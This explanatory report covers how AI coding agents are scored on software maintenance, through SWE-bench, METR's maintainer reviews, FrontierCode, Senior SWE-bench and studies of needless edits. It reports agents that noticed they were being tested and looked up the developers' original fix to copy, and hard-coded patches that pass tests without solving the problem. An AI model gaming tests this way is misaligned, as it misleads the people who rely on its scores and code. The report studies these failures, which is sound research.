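# Evaluating AI Agents on Software Maintenance

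## What software maintenance is and how coding agents are scored

Software maintenance means changing an existing program to fix faults, add features, adapt it to a new environment, improve its structure or prevent later problems. Programmers now give a growing share of this work to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model (a system that generates text and code) running inside a harness, a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code.

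Researchers mostly score coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. Usually the agent changes a codebase once and the evaluators immediately run tests on the result. The score shows whether the change works at that moment, but almost nothing about whether the next programmer will be able to build on it. Companies also train models on tasks of the same design, so a gap in the scoring could affect how agents behave as well as how they rank. Do this scoring and the training rewards built on it favour visible new output over preserving and repairing existing code?

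### The kinds of maintenance

*Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 14764:2022, distinguishes five kinds of maintenance. An online shop can provide an example of each.

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Repair a problem that someone has discovered | The checkout adds sales tax twice, and a programmer removes the second addition |
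| Preventive | Repair a hidden fault before it causes trouble in use | Order numbers will outgrow their storage field next spring, and a programmer widens it now |
| Adaptive | Keep the program usable when its environment changes | The payment company retires its old interface, and a programmer moves the shop to the new one |
| Additive | Add functions or features | A programmer gives customers a wish list |
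| Perfective | Improve speed, user information, ease of maintenance or similar attributes | A programmer splits a 900-line pricing function into parts without changing any price |

The pricing example is a refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. ISO/IEC/IEEE count corrective and preventive work as corrections and the rest as enhancements, but some organisations do not treat adaptive work as enhancement. A large enough addition counts as a new development project rather than maintenance.

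Older studies have no additive class and put new features under "perfective". In the 1970s, 60 percent of maintenance was perfective, and much of that work consisted of features that users had asked for, though readers may take the term to mean tidying up code.

### How much of the cost is maintenance

A common estimate puts maintenance at 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-running maintenance, repeats this estimate and cites *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a classic on managing software projects. But Brooks gives a much lower figure, saying that maintaining a widely used program typically costs 40 percent or more of what it cost to develop. At 40 percent, maintenance would make up about 29 percent of the lifetime cost. To reach 60 to 80 percent, it would have to cost 1.5 to 4 times as much as development.

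The high figures may owe more to *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978), which mentions "rough estimates" as high as 75 to 80 percent of programming resources. The paper gives these estimates as background, and they did not come from its questionnaire, which 69 of 120 organisations answered. Lientz and Swanson then surveyed 487 organisations and found that staff spent about half their time on maintenance, according to Jim Bird's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* in DZone. Bird went back to their book after finding four sources that each gave a different breakdown of what seemed to be the same study.

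Published estimates of maintenance's share vary partly because they measure it against different totals. Koskinen (2015), in *Software Maintenance Costs*, lists shares from just over 50 to more than 90 percent, some of total software cost and others of the computing department's budget or staff time. Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, report two shares from a single survey of Norwegian organisations in 2013. Maintenance took 73 percent of combined development and maintenance effort, but 41 percent of all the computing departments' work, which included user support and running the systems.

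Nearly all of these numbers are also managers' estimates. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) examined recorded changes to the Linux kernel, the GCC compilers and a commercial real-time product. More than half of the changes were corrective, compared with 17.4 percent of effort in the 1978 survey. The two figures need not match, because one is a share of changes and the other a share of time, and operating systems are not business software. Still, only about half of the managers surveyed in 1978 said they had reasonably accurate data for that question, and Schach and colleagues doubt that even those managers did.

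Estimates of maintenance costs can also suffer from survivorship bias. *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (The Shape of Code, 2017) uses data on IBM mainframe software to estimate an average ratio of about 0.81, which would make maintenance roughly 45 percent of the total cost. Most applications in the data were retired early and needed little maintenance, while a few stayed in use for a long time and needed a great deal. A survey of the programs in use on a given day would therefore find mostly long-lived ones, and about 79 percent of the programs surveyed will cost more to maintain than they did to write. The calculation assumes a constant yearly maintenance cost, which the article acknowledges is a weakness.

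Organisations with software already running probably spend around half or more of their programming effort on maintaining it. Maintenance's share of the effort over a typical program's lifetime is much less certain, and could well be under half.

### Why existing software gets harder to change

Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady began formulating their "laws of software evolution" in 1974, and the list grew to eight over the next two decades. The laws apply to programs that do a job in the real world, not to those that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as a solver for a chess puzzle.

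Half of the laws describe the program. It must keep changing or it becomes steadily less satisfactory. Its complexity rises as it changes, unless someone works to limit it. It must keep gaining functions to keep users satisfied, and its quality will appear to decline unless its maintainers rigorously adapt it to its surroundings. The other half describe the development process, which regulates itself and keeps a roughly constant overall rate of work over the program's life. Each release adds about the same amount, because people stop understanding a system that grows too fast. Development is also a feedback system with many loops, and nobody can improve it much without treating it as one.

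Under Lehman's laws on complexity and quality, software grows more complex and declines in quality unless maintainers work to keep its structure sound. Chen and colleagues omit this condition when they summarise Lehman as having shown that quality inherently degrades as maintenance goes on. The condition matters here because a maintainer, human or otherwise, can either do that work or neglect it.

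Brooks explains the decay more mechanically. He estimates that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. A programmer who makes the smallest possible repair deals with the obvious local symptom and misses effects elsewhere in the system. When a change breaks something that worked before, programmers call it a regression. The textbook defence is to rerun all the old tests after every fix, which Brooks already complained was expensive.

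A program's resistance to all this is called maintainability. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard on software quality, defines it as the degree of effectiveness and efficiency with which the intended maintainers can modify a product, and ISO/IEC/IEEE use almost the same definition. Chen and colleagues paraphrase the standard as requiring modification "without introducing defects or degrading existing quality", so they measure maintainability by whether tests keep passing as the code evolves. This measures effectiveness but can miss efficiency. If every change to a codebase succeeds but takes three times as long as it should, the code is hard to maintain even though all the tests pass.

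Technical debt is the same idea applied to a single change. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the extra work that a change meeting an immediate requirement can create later. For example, a programmer might meet today's requirement by copying a discount rule into three files, because that is quicker than sharing one version. Anyone who later changes the rule has to find all three copies.

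### How SWE-bench builds and scores a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring coding agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers keep repositories (a project's files and their history). Users of a project open issues there to report bugs or request features. To resolve an issue, a programmer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it for review as a pull request. If the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the project.

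Jimenez and colleagues turned this record into tasks as follows.

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix.
3. For each candidate they took the code as it stood before the pull request, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request, which is the reference patch, and ran the tests again.
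4. They threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, along with those that would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the old codebase, which averages about 438,000 lines. It does not receive the reference patch or the new tests. It has to write its own patch, which may look nothing like the developers'.

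Two groups of tests then decide the score. Write *S* for the old code and *R(S)* for the code after the reference patch. A fail-to-pass test fails on *S* and passes on *R(S)*, so it shows whether the problem in the issue has gone. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so it shows whether older behaviour has survived. If the agent's patch turns the old code into *A(S)*, the scoring rule is:

> resolved = 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes on *A(S)*, and 0 otherwise.

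The resolve rate is the share of tasks that score 1. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 more tests of existing behaviour. Patches get no partial credit, and how a patch achieves its result does not affect its score.

In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a revised set of tasks. The original tasks had overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and environments that were hard to set up, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). The revision made the tasks fairer, but agents were still scored on whether their code passed the tests.

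The rule leaves something out. Suppose a user complains that a function that reads file sizes crashes on "2KB".

```
# Old code: handles plain numbers only
parse_size(text):
    return integer(text)

# Patch A: hard-coded
parse_size(text):
    if text == "2KB": return 2048
    return integer(text)

# Patch B: general
UNITS = {"KB": 1024, "MB": 1024^2, "GB": 1024^3}
parse_size(text):
    for unit, factor in UNITS:
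        if text ends with unit:
            return integer(text without unit) * factor
    return integer(text)

# Scoring tests
parse_size("2KB") == 2048     # fail-to-pass
parse_size("512") == 512      # pass-to-pass
```

Both patches pass both tests, so both count as resolved, but Patch A will crash on "3KB". An agent could write Patch A without seeing the test, because issues often quote the input that fails.

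A third test, on "3KB", would expose patch A, but adding tests helps only with wrong behaviour. A patch C could handle every unit correctly but paste the conversion table into each of the six places where the program reads a size. No test of behaviour would tell C from B, but anyone adding terabytes to C would have to edit all six copies. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks in general have this problem, because a brittle fix and a clean, extensible one can pass the same tests and differ only in how well they handle later changes.

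### Where a bias towards new output could enter

SWE-bench tasks are mostly bug fixes, which are corrective maintenance, but they also include feature requests, which are additive maintenance. The standard benchmarks therefore do test maintenance. They also test preservation, since an agent that breaks one pass-to-pass test fails the whole task. If the scoring does favour new output, the bias must come less directly, from the choice of tasks, from scoring at a single moment, or from rewarding only changes.

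SWE-bench includes a pull request only if some test fails before it and passes after it. This rule normally excludes pure refactorings, which leave behaviour unchanged, as well as rewritten documentation and many upgrades of dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on. Even benchmarks designed around maintenance make similar cuts. Pan and colleagues exclude pure refactorings, documentation-only changes and dependency-only updates, and Chen and colleagues use only stretches of history in which the dependencies stay the same. These changes are left out because a test suite cannot distinguish a good patch from an empty one when no test changes its result. If agents do much worse on refactoring and upgrade tasks than on bug fixes, the usual selection may have been hiding a weakness, although those tasks may also just be harder.

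Scoring at a single moment is a different problem, and better task selection would not cure it. Each SWE-bench task starts from code that the developers wrote, and nothing later depends on the agent's patch. An agent therefore never has to work on top of its own earlier changes, as Pan and colleagues point out, and any technical debt falls due after the marking is over. Several kinds of case test this:

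- reviews in which maintainers judge patches that passed the tests, and turn some of them down;
- sequential benchmarks, in which the agent's earlier changes stay in the code for its later tasks;
- controlled comparisons of later work on agent-written and human-written code;
- repeated editing of documents, where small losses can pile up in the same way.

Field studies of repositories that adopted agents are also relevant. They cover months of real use, but the effect of scoring is hard to separate from everything else that changed when the agents were introduced.

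Fail-to-pass tests are chosen because they fail on the untouched code, so an agent that submits nothing scores zero on every task. If developers train a model on such scores, it is never rewarded for leaving sound code alone. Yet real projects receive many reports that require no edit, because someone has already fixed the bug or the user misread the manual. Pass-to-pass tests discourage some unnecessary edits, since an agent that edits too freely risks breaking one, but they don't penalise edits that cause no damage the tests detect. The relevant evidence here is experiments that give agents code needing no change, and the way developers compute rewards in training.

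## Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

Open-source maintainers look at more than test results when they decide whether to merge a patch. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would merge agent patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as resolved. The maintainers rejected roughly half.

### How METR ran the reviews

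METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. All the patches came from earlier benchmark runs by the research group Epoch AI.

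METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers then reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. They also estimated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but this does not seem to have made them harsher or more lenient.

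METR helped the agents by deleting their leftover debugging files and by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the reference patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. Many of the rejections were probably over minor problems, because the maintainers judged about 85 percent of the reference patches to be at least 80 percent of the way to mergeable.

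### How many patches the maintainers accepted

METR treated the 68 percent as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divided by it:

> adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

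On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39 percent of the patches that passed, or 58 percent after adjustment. METR's "roughly half" falls between these last two figures.

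The adjustment assumes that fussy reviewers reject good agent patches at the same rate as good human ones. This may be slightly wrong, because human contributors had usually revised their patches after feedback, and the reviewers may have recognised some of those patches. But even the smaller gap is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer judged more than 80 percent of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so finishing touches don't explain the gap either. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation between projects may be due to the reviewers.

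METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell to 50 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that relying on the tests gives a large overestimate.

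### Why they turned patches down

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

More thorough tests could catch many of the patches that don't fix the issue or that break other code, but not those whose only fault is poor code quality.

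Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as Anthropic's models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the issue. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, though many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The test score barely reflected this improvement, since 63 of its patches passed, compared with 60 for Opus 4. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

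This is some evidence that the scoring is biased, because a developer who looked only at the resolve rate would have seen little difference between these three models. It is weaker evidence about training, because code quality improved between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 even though the standard benchmarks did not measure it.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If that is right, benchmark progress increasingly overstates progress towards mergeable code. But METR calls this only weak evidence. The estimate comes from lines fitted to five models, and with a standard error of 5.5 points it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Without GPT-5, the only model in the study that was not state of the art on release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error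 of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim the gap shows that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and try again. The reviewers had no continuous integration, the automatic builds and checks that normally run on every pull request. The issues were old, and the agents all used the same harness. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

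The study is good evidence that test scores in 2024 and 2025 overstated how many first drafts were ready to merge. It is still unknown how many of the others the agents could have fixed after a round of comments.

### Tests that reject good patches

Test scores can also be too low. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. It found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. The sample was not random, but correcting for an error rate of that size made little difference to the results.

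OpenAI found much more serious problems elsewhere. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and to tasks leaking into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too.

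The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents investigated each one in its own codebase, running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent.

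Most of the faults make good patches fail. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, and some prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so for 4.1 percent.

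OpenAI attributes the strict tests to how these benchmarks are built. The tests come from pull requests, where developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to judge every other way of solving the problem.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. For others, the model may have guessed a missing detail or remembered it from training.

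Fixing the overly strict tests would raise scores and fixing the weak ones would lower them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### FrontierCode

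Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark in June 2026 that tries to automate the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers built the tasks and the marking criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task.

| What FrontierCode checks | How |
|---|---|
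| Behaviour | Tests run on the patched code. If a task has many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the agent's function names |
| Regressions and tidiness | The project's own build, test and style commands must succeed |
| The agent's own tests | They run on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits apply to which files the agent changes, how many lines, and sometimes which part of a file |
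| Code quality | A language model reviews the patch against written criteria |

Running the agent's own tests on the old code catches any that would pass whether or not the bug was there. This check works better for bug fixes than for new features, because a test that calls a function the agent has just added will fail on the old code no matter what it checks.

The scope limits penalise unneeded edits even when they break nothing.

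Each criterion is either a blocker, which would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, or a non-blocker, such as readability. The scoring rule is:

> score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, and otherwise the weighted share of all criteria that it meets

Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run to several lines. Simplified, the two approaches look like this:

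```
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is the standard error stream. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning in the second version would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 scored zero, even though its patch would have passed a test of present behaviour.

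To make the criteria hard to cheat, Cognition has each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author then writes a good solution that differs from the reference one, to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere they describe the same 81 percent as a reduction in errors of both kinds. They kept the tasks private so that models could not train on them, which makes an outside audit like OpenAI's difficult.

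When FrontierCode came out, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3 percent. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition then released a harder benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43 percent more blockers, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Many of the criteria test thoroughness, which Brooks found lacking in programmers who repair only the local symptom. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and the agent has to find and fix both.

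Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and no patch can score more than 100 percent, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5 percent of its attempts. That is a lot of mergeable patches, given how demanding the criteria are. It is unclear how many of the other attempts failed on quality, because a patch that doesn't work also scores zero.

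Cognition sells coding models, so it has a stake in these results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes SWE-2 with a score of 50.0 percent on FrontierCode 1.1, within five points of the score Opus 5.5 later reached. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9 percent, almost 22 points behind Opus 5.5, so Cognition evidently did not design the new version to flatter its own model. Artificial Analysis provides some outside checking in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, which includes its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks.

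### Senior SWE-bench

Snorkel AI, which builds data for training and testing models, takes a similar approach but reports separately whether code works and whether it is good. This makes its benchmark more useful for measuring what tests miss.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks, which include building features and tracking down bugs that show up only when the program runs. The task instructions read like a message from a colleague. One example is 639 characters long, compared with 6,008 for a SWE-bench Pro prompt that names about 39 functions, files and other pieces of code. Fixed tests would reject many good solutions because the task instructions are so loose, so for feature tasks an agent follows instructions from experts to write tests that suit each submission.

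A patch that passes the behavioural tests is a "basic solve". For a "tasteful solve" it must also:

- score more than 0.5 on a set of criteria written for the task;
- keep code bloat below a factor of two;
- score more than 2 out of 5 for following the codebase's practices;
- score more than 2 out of 5 for relative taste.

These are fairly low bars, and language models do the judging. Even so, many working patches fell short. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these results in early July:

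| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

Anyone choosing between these four models on test results alone would have picked GPT-5.5, whose patches most often fell short on quality. METR's maintainers had also found GPT-5 weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

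Some agents also realised they were taking a test. Ehrenberg found signs of this in 49 percent of Claude Fable 5's attempts, against 16.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that showed these signs often looked for the developers' original fix, and an agent that copies that fix can get a tasteful solve without designing anything. Snorkel AI responded by restricting internet access and leaving out tasks on which an agent had successfully cheated. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark has a similar rule, which gives zero to attempts flagged for unfair internet use.

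Snorkel AI updated its results on July 30. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7 percent tasteful solves, or 33 of the 95 remaining tasks each. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one.

GPT-5.5's tasteful rate changed the most, rising from 15.9 to 29.5 percent in just over three weeks, although the model was the same. Snorkel AI had replaced its single judge with a panel of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, partly to ease worries that a judge might favour models from its own maker. It had also moved to three attempts per task and changed which tasks counted. The panel was slightly stricter on average, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the rise, and Ehrenberg doesn't say what does. Until the cause is known, small differences between models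 in tasteful solves mean little, and GPT-5.5's last place in early July may have been partly due to the judge.

The gap between working and tasteful code is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 5 had the highest basic rate in the update, at 62.1 percent, but its tasteful rate was 27 points lower.

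## Changing code that needed no change

The maintainers in METR's study judged fixes for real bugs. Maintainers also have to recognise bug reports that need no fix, and avoid changing more than a fix requires. Two studies from 2026 test coding agents on these skills. One gave agents bug reports about code that already worked. The other, from Microsoft, took successful patches apart to find out how much of each the task needed.

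### Bug reports that are out of date

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tests agents on out-of-date reports with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers applied the reference patch to each codebase before giving the agent the original issue, so the right response is to leave the program alone. Added tests, comments or documentation don't affect the score, but any change to executable code counts as a failure.

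In the main experiment, agents could easily find out that the code was already fixed, because the fix was the latest commit and they could run the project's tests straight away. Even so, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B made needless edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right.

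How much unneeded edits matter in practice depends partly on how many bug reports are out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up to 49 percent of bug reports. But a duplicate report of an unfixed bug still needs a fix, so the share of reports that need no edit is probably lower.

How much a needless edit matters also depends on what it does, but FixedBench counts harmless and harmful edits alike. Of the runs in which Sonnet 4.6 edited needlessly, 87 percent included a fix for a similar problem that the issue had not described, and 47 percent included an edit with no effect on behaviour. Some of these fixes may have been improvements, and FrontierCode 2.0 rewards agents for finding a second bug like the reported one. But in FixedBench the reported bug no longer existed, and a reviewer would still have to check every edit.

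### Telling agents that they may stop

Gloaguen and colleagues tested two of the models with four sets of instructions. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of 4 to 7 points.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
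| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug. If it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The third set of instructions, which asked agents to reproduce the bug first, made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, even though failing to trigger a bug is good evidence that it is gone. These instructions still end with an order to fix the bug, so an agent that follows them literally has no way to stop without changing code. The order to edit the codebase has the same problem, so the plain issue is the fairest test of what agents do by default.

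Records of Sonnet 4.6's runs support this explanation. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label what the agent did in each run, after checking its labels against their own on 50 runs. Under the "reproduce, then fix" instructions, the agent recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent of runs, but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. With explicit permission to stop, it recognised this about as often, in 81.0 percent of runs, but left the code alone in 80.5 percent.

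Under the plain prompt, the bigger problem was failing to identify that the bug was already fixed. Sonnet 4.6 identified this in 91 percent of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 26 percent of the runs where it made needless edits. It was also about twice as likely to have checked the project's history in the runs where it made no edits.

More reasoning barely helped. Gloaguen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort, and the share of tasks it correctly left alone rose from 61.5 percent at the lowest level to 63.3, 64.3 and then 65.8 percent at the highest. The rise was not statistically significant. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5 percent at the highest level, so the two runs at that level differed by more than the lowest and highest levels did.

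Allowing the agents to stop did not make them worse at fixing real bugs in the ordinary versions of these tasks. Sonnet 4.6 resolved between 70.0 and 72.5 percent under all four sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 mini had its best resolve rate, 69.0 percent, when told to edit the codebase, but it also made the most needless edits under that instruction. The differences in resolve rate are within the margin of error, but a developer who chose instructions by resolve rate alone could easily have picked the ones that led to the most needless edits.

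### Code that is only partly fixed

Real projects also contain failed repairs. To test how agents handle them, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the issues, and kept 150 cases in which its patch did not work. They applied each bad patch and gave the same issue to other agents, which this time had to edit the code.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Left the broken code alone, given only the issue | 70.7% | 77.3% |
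| Left the broken code alone, given permission to stop | 81.3% | 93.6% |
| Resolved the issue, given only the issue | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Resolved the issue, given permission to stop | 6.0% | 2.9% |

The instructions that best prevented needless edits also made agents more likely to leave broken code unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues describe this as replacing one failure with another and do not say how to avoid both.

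The results under the plain prompt are at least as worrying. Both models left broken code alone more often than they left working code alone (70.7 against 65.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and 77.3 against 60.5 percent for GPT-5.4 mini). The comparison isn't exact, because the 150 tasks with broken code are ones that GPT-5 nano had failed, so they tend to be hard. But the agents resolved 27.3 and 24.4 percent of the same tasks when they started without the bad patch, and starting from an earlier failed patch cut their success rate by more than two thirds.

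A simple bias towards action can't explain this, since it would make agents edit the broken code too. The agents may instead have been looking for signs that somebody had dealt with the issue, without checking whether the repair worked. Other results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 correctly left fixed code alone in 65.0 percent of tasks, but only 50.0 percent when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and the ready-made test environment. When they instead added a test that showed the bug was gone, it did so in 72.7 percent. If this explanation is right, agents need to get better at telling working code from broken code, and instructions that make them more or less willing to edit won't solve the problem.

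### Whether a large patch is a bloated one

Agents can also change too much when a fix is necessary. The usual evidence is the size of their patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung et al., 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified with the reference patches. The median system changed 122 percent more lines than the developers did. The paper treats this as verbosity, but it also found that the four systems with the largest patches were the four that most often left in tests or scripts for reproducing the bug.

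Size is a better guide to unnecessary editing when the smallest possible fix is known. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions, so that undoing the damage was always a minimal repair. Half of the repairs needed a change to only one token, such as a name or an operator. For one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input checks and handling for missing values. Human reviewers examined 100 of the most oversized repairs. Of those they could decide on, they judged that 82 percent contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

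Zhu and colleagues also found that asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut excess editing by about a third, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues had found that systems with such an instruction produced patches about as large as systems without one, but they were comparing different systems. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models with and without the instruction, so their result is better evidence about prompting, although it covers only short functions. More reasoning reduced excess edits for some models and increased them for others.

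In a full codebase, the reference patch is one of many possible solutions, and its size partly reflects how the benchmark's creators built the task. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches were larger than the reference patches on one benchmark of new features and smaller on another. On the second, comments and built-in documentation made up a third of the lines in the reference patches. A small patch can also be incomplete, and failed attempts were smaller than the reference more often than successful ones were.

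### Testing which parts of a patch are needed

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, directly measured whether edits were necessary. They took 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. All the runs used GitHub Copilot CLI, a harness from Microsoft, the researchers' employer. For each run they did the following.

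1. They replayed the agent's edits and recorded which step had last written each line.
2. They split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
3. They undid one block, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests.
4. If a test failed, they marked the block as needed. If every test passed, they marked it as unneeded.

They then graded the developers' own patches in the same way. The score for a patch is its necessity precision:

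> necessity precision = needed blocks ÷ all blocks

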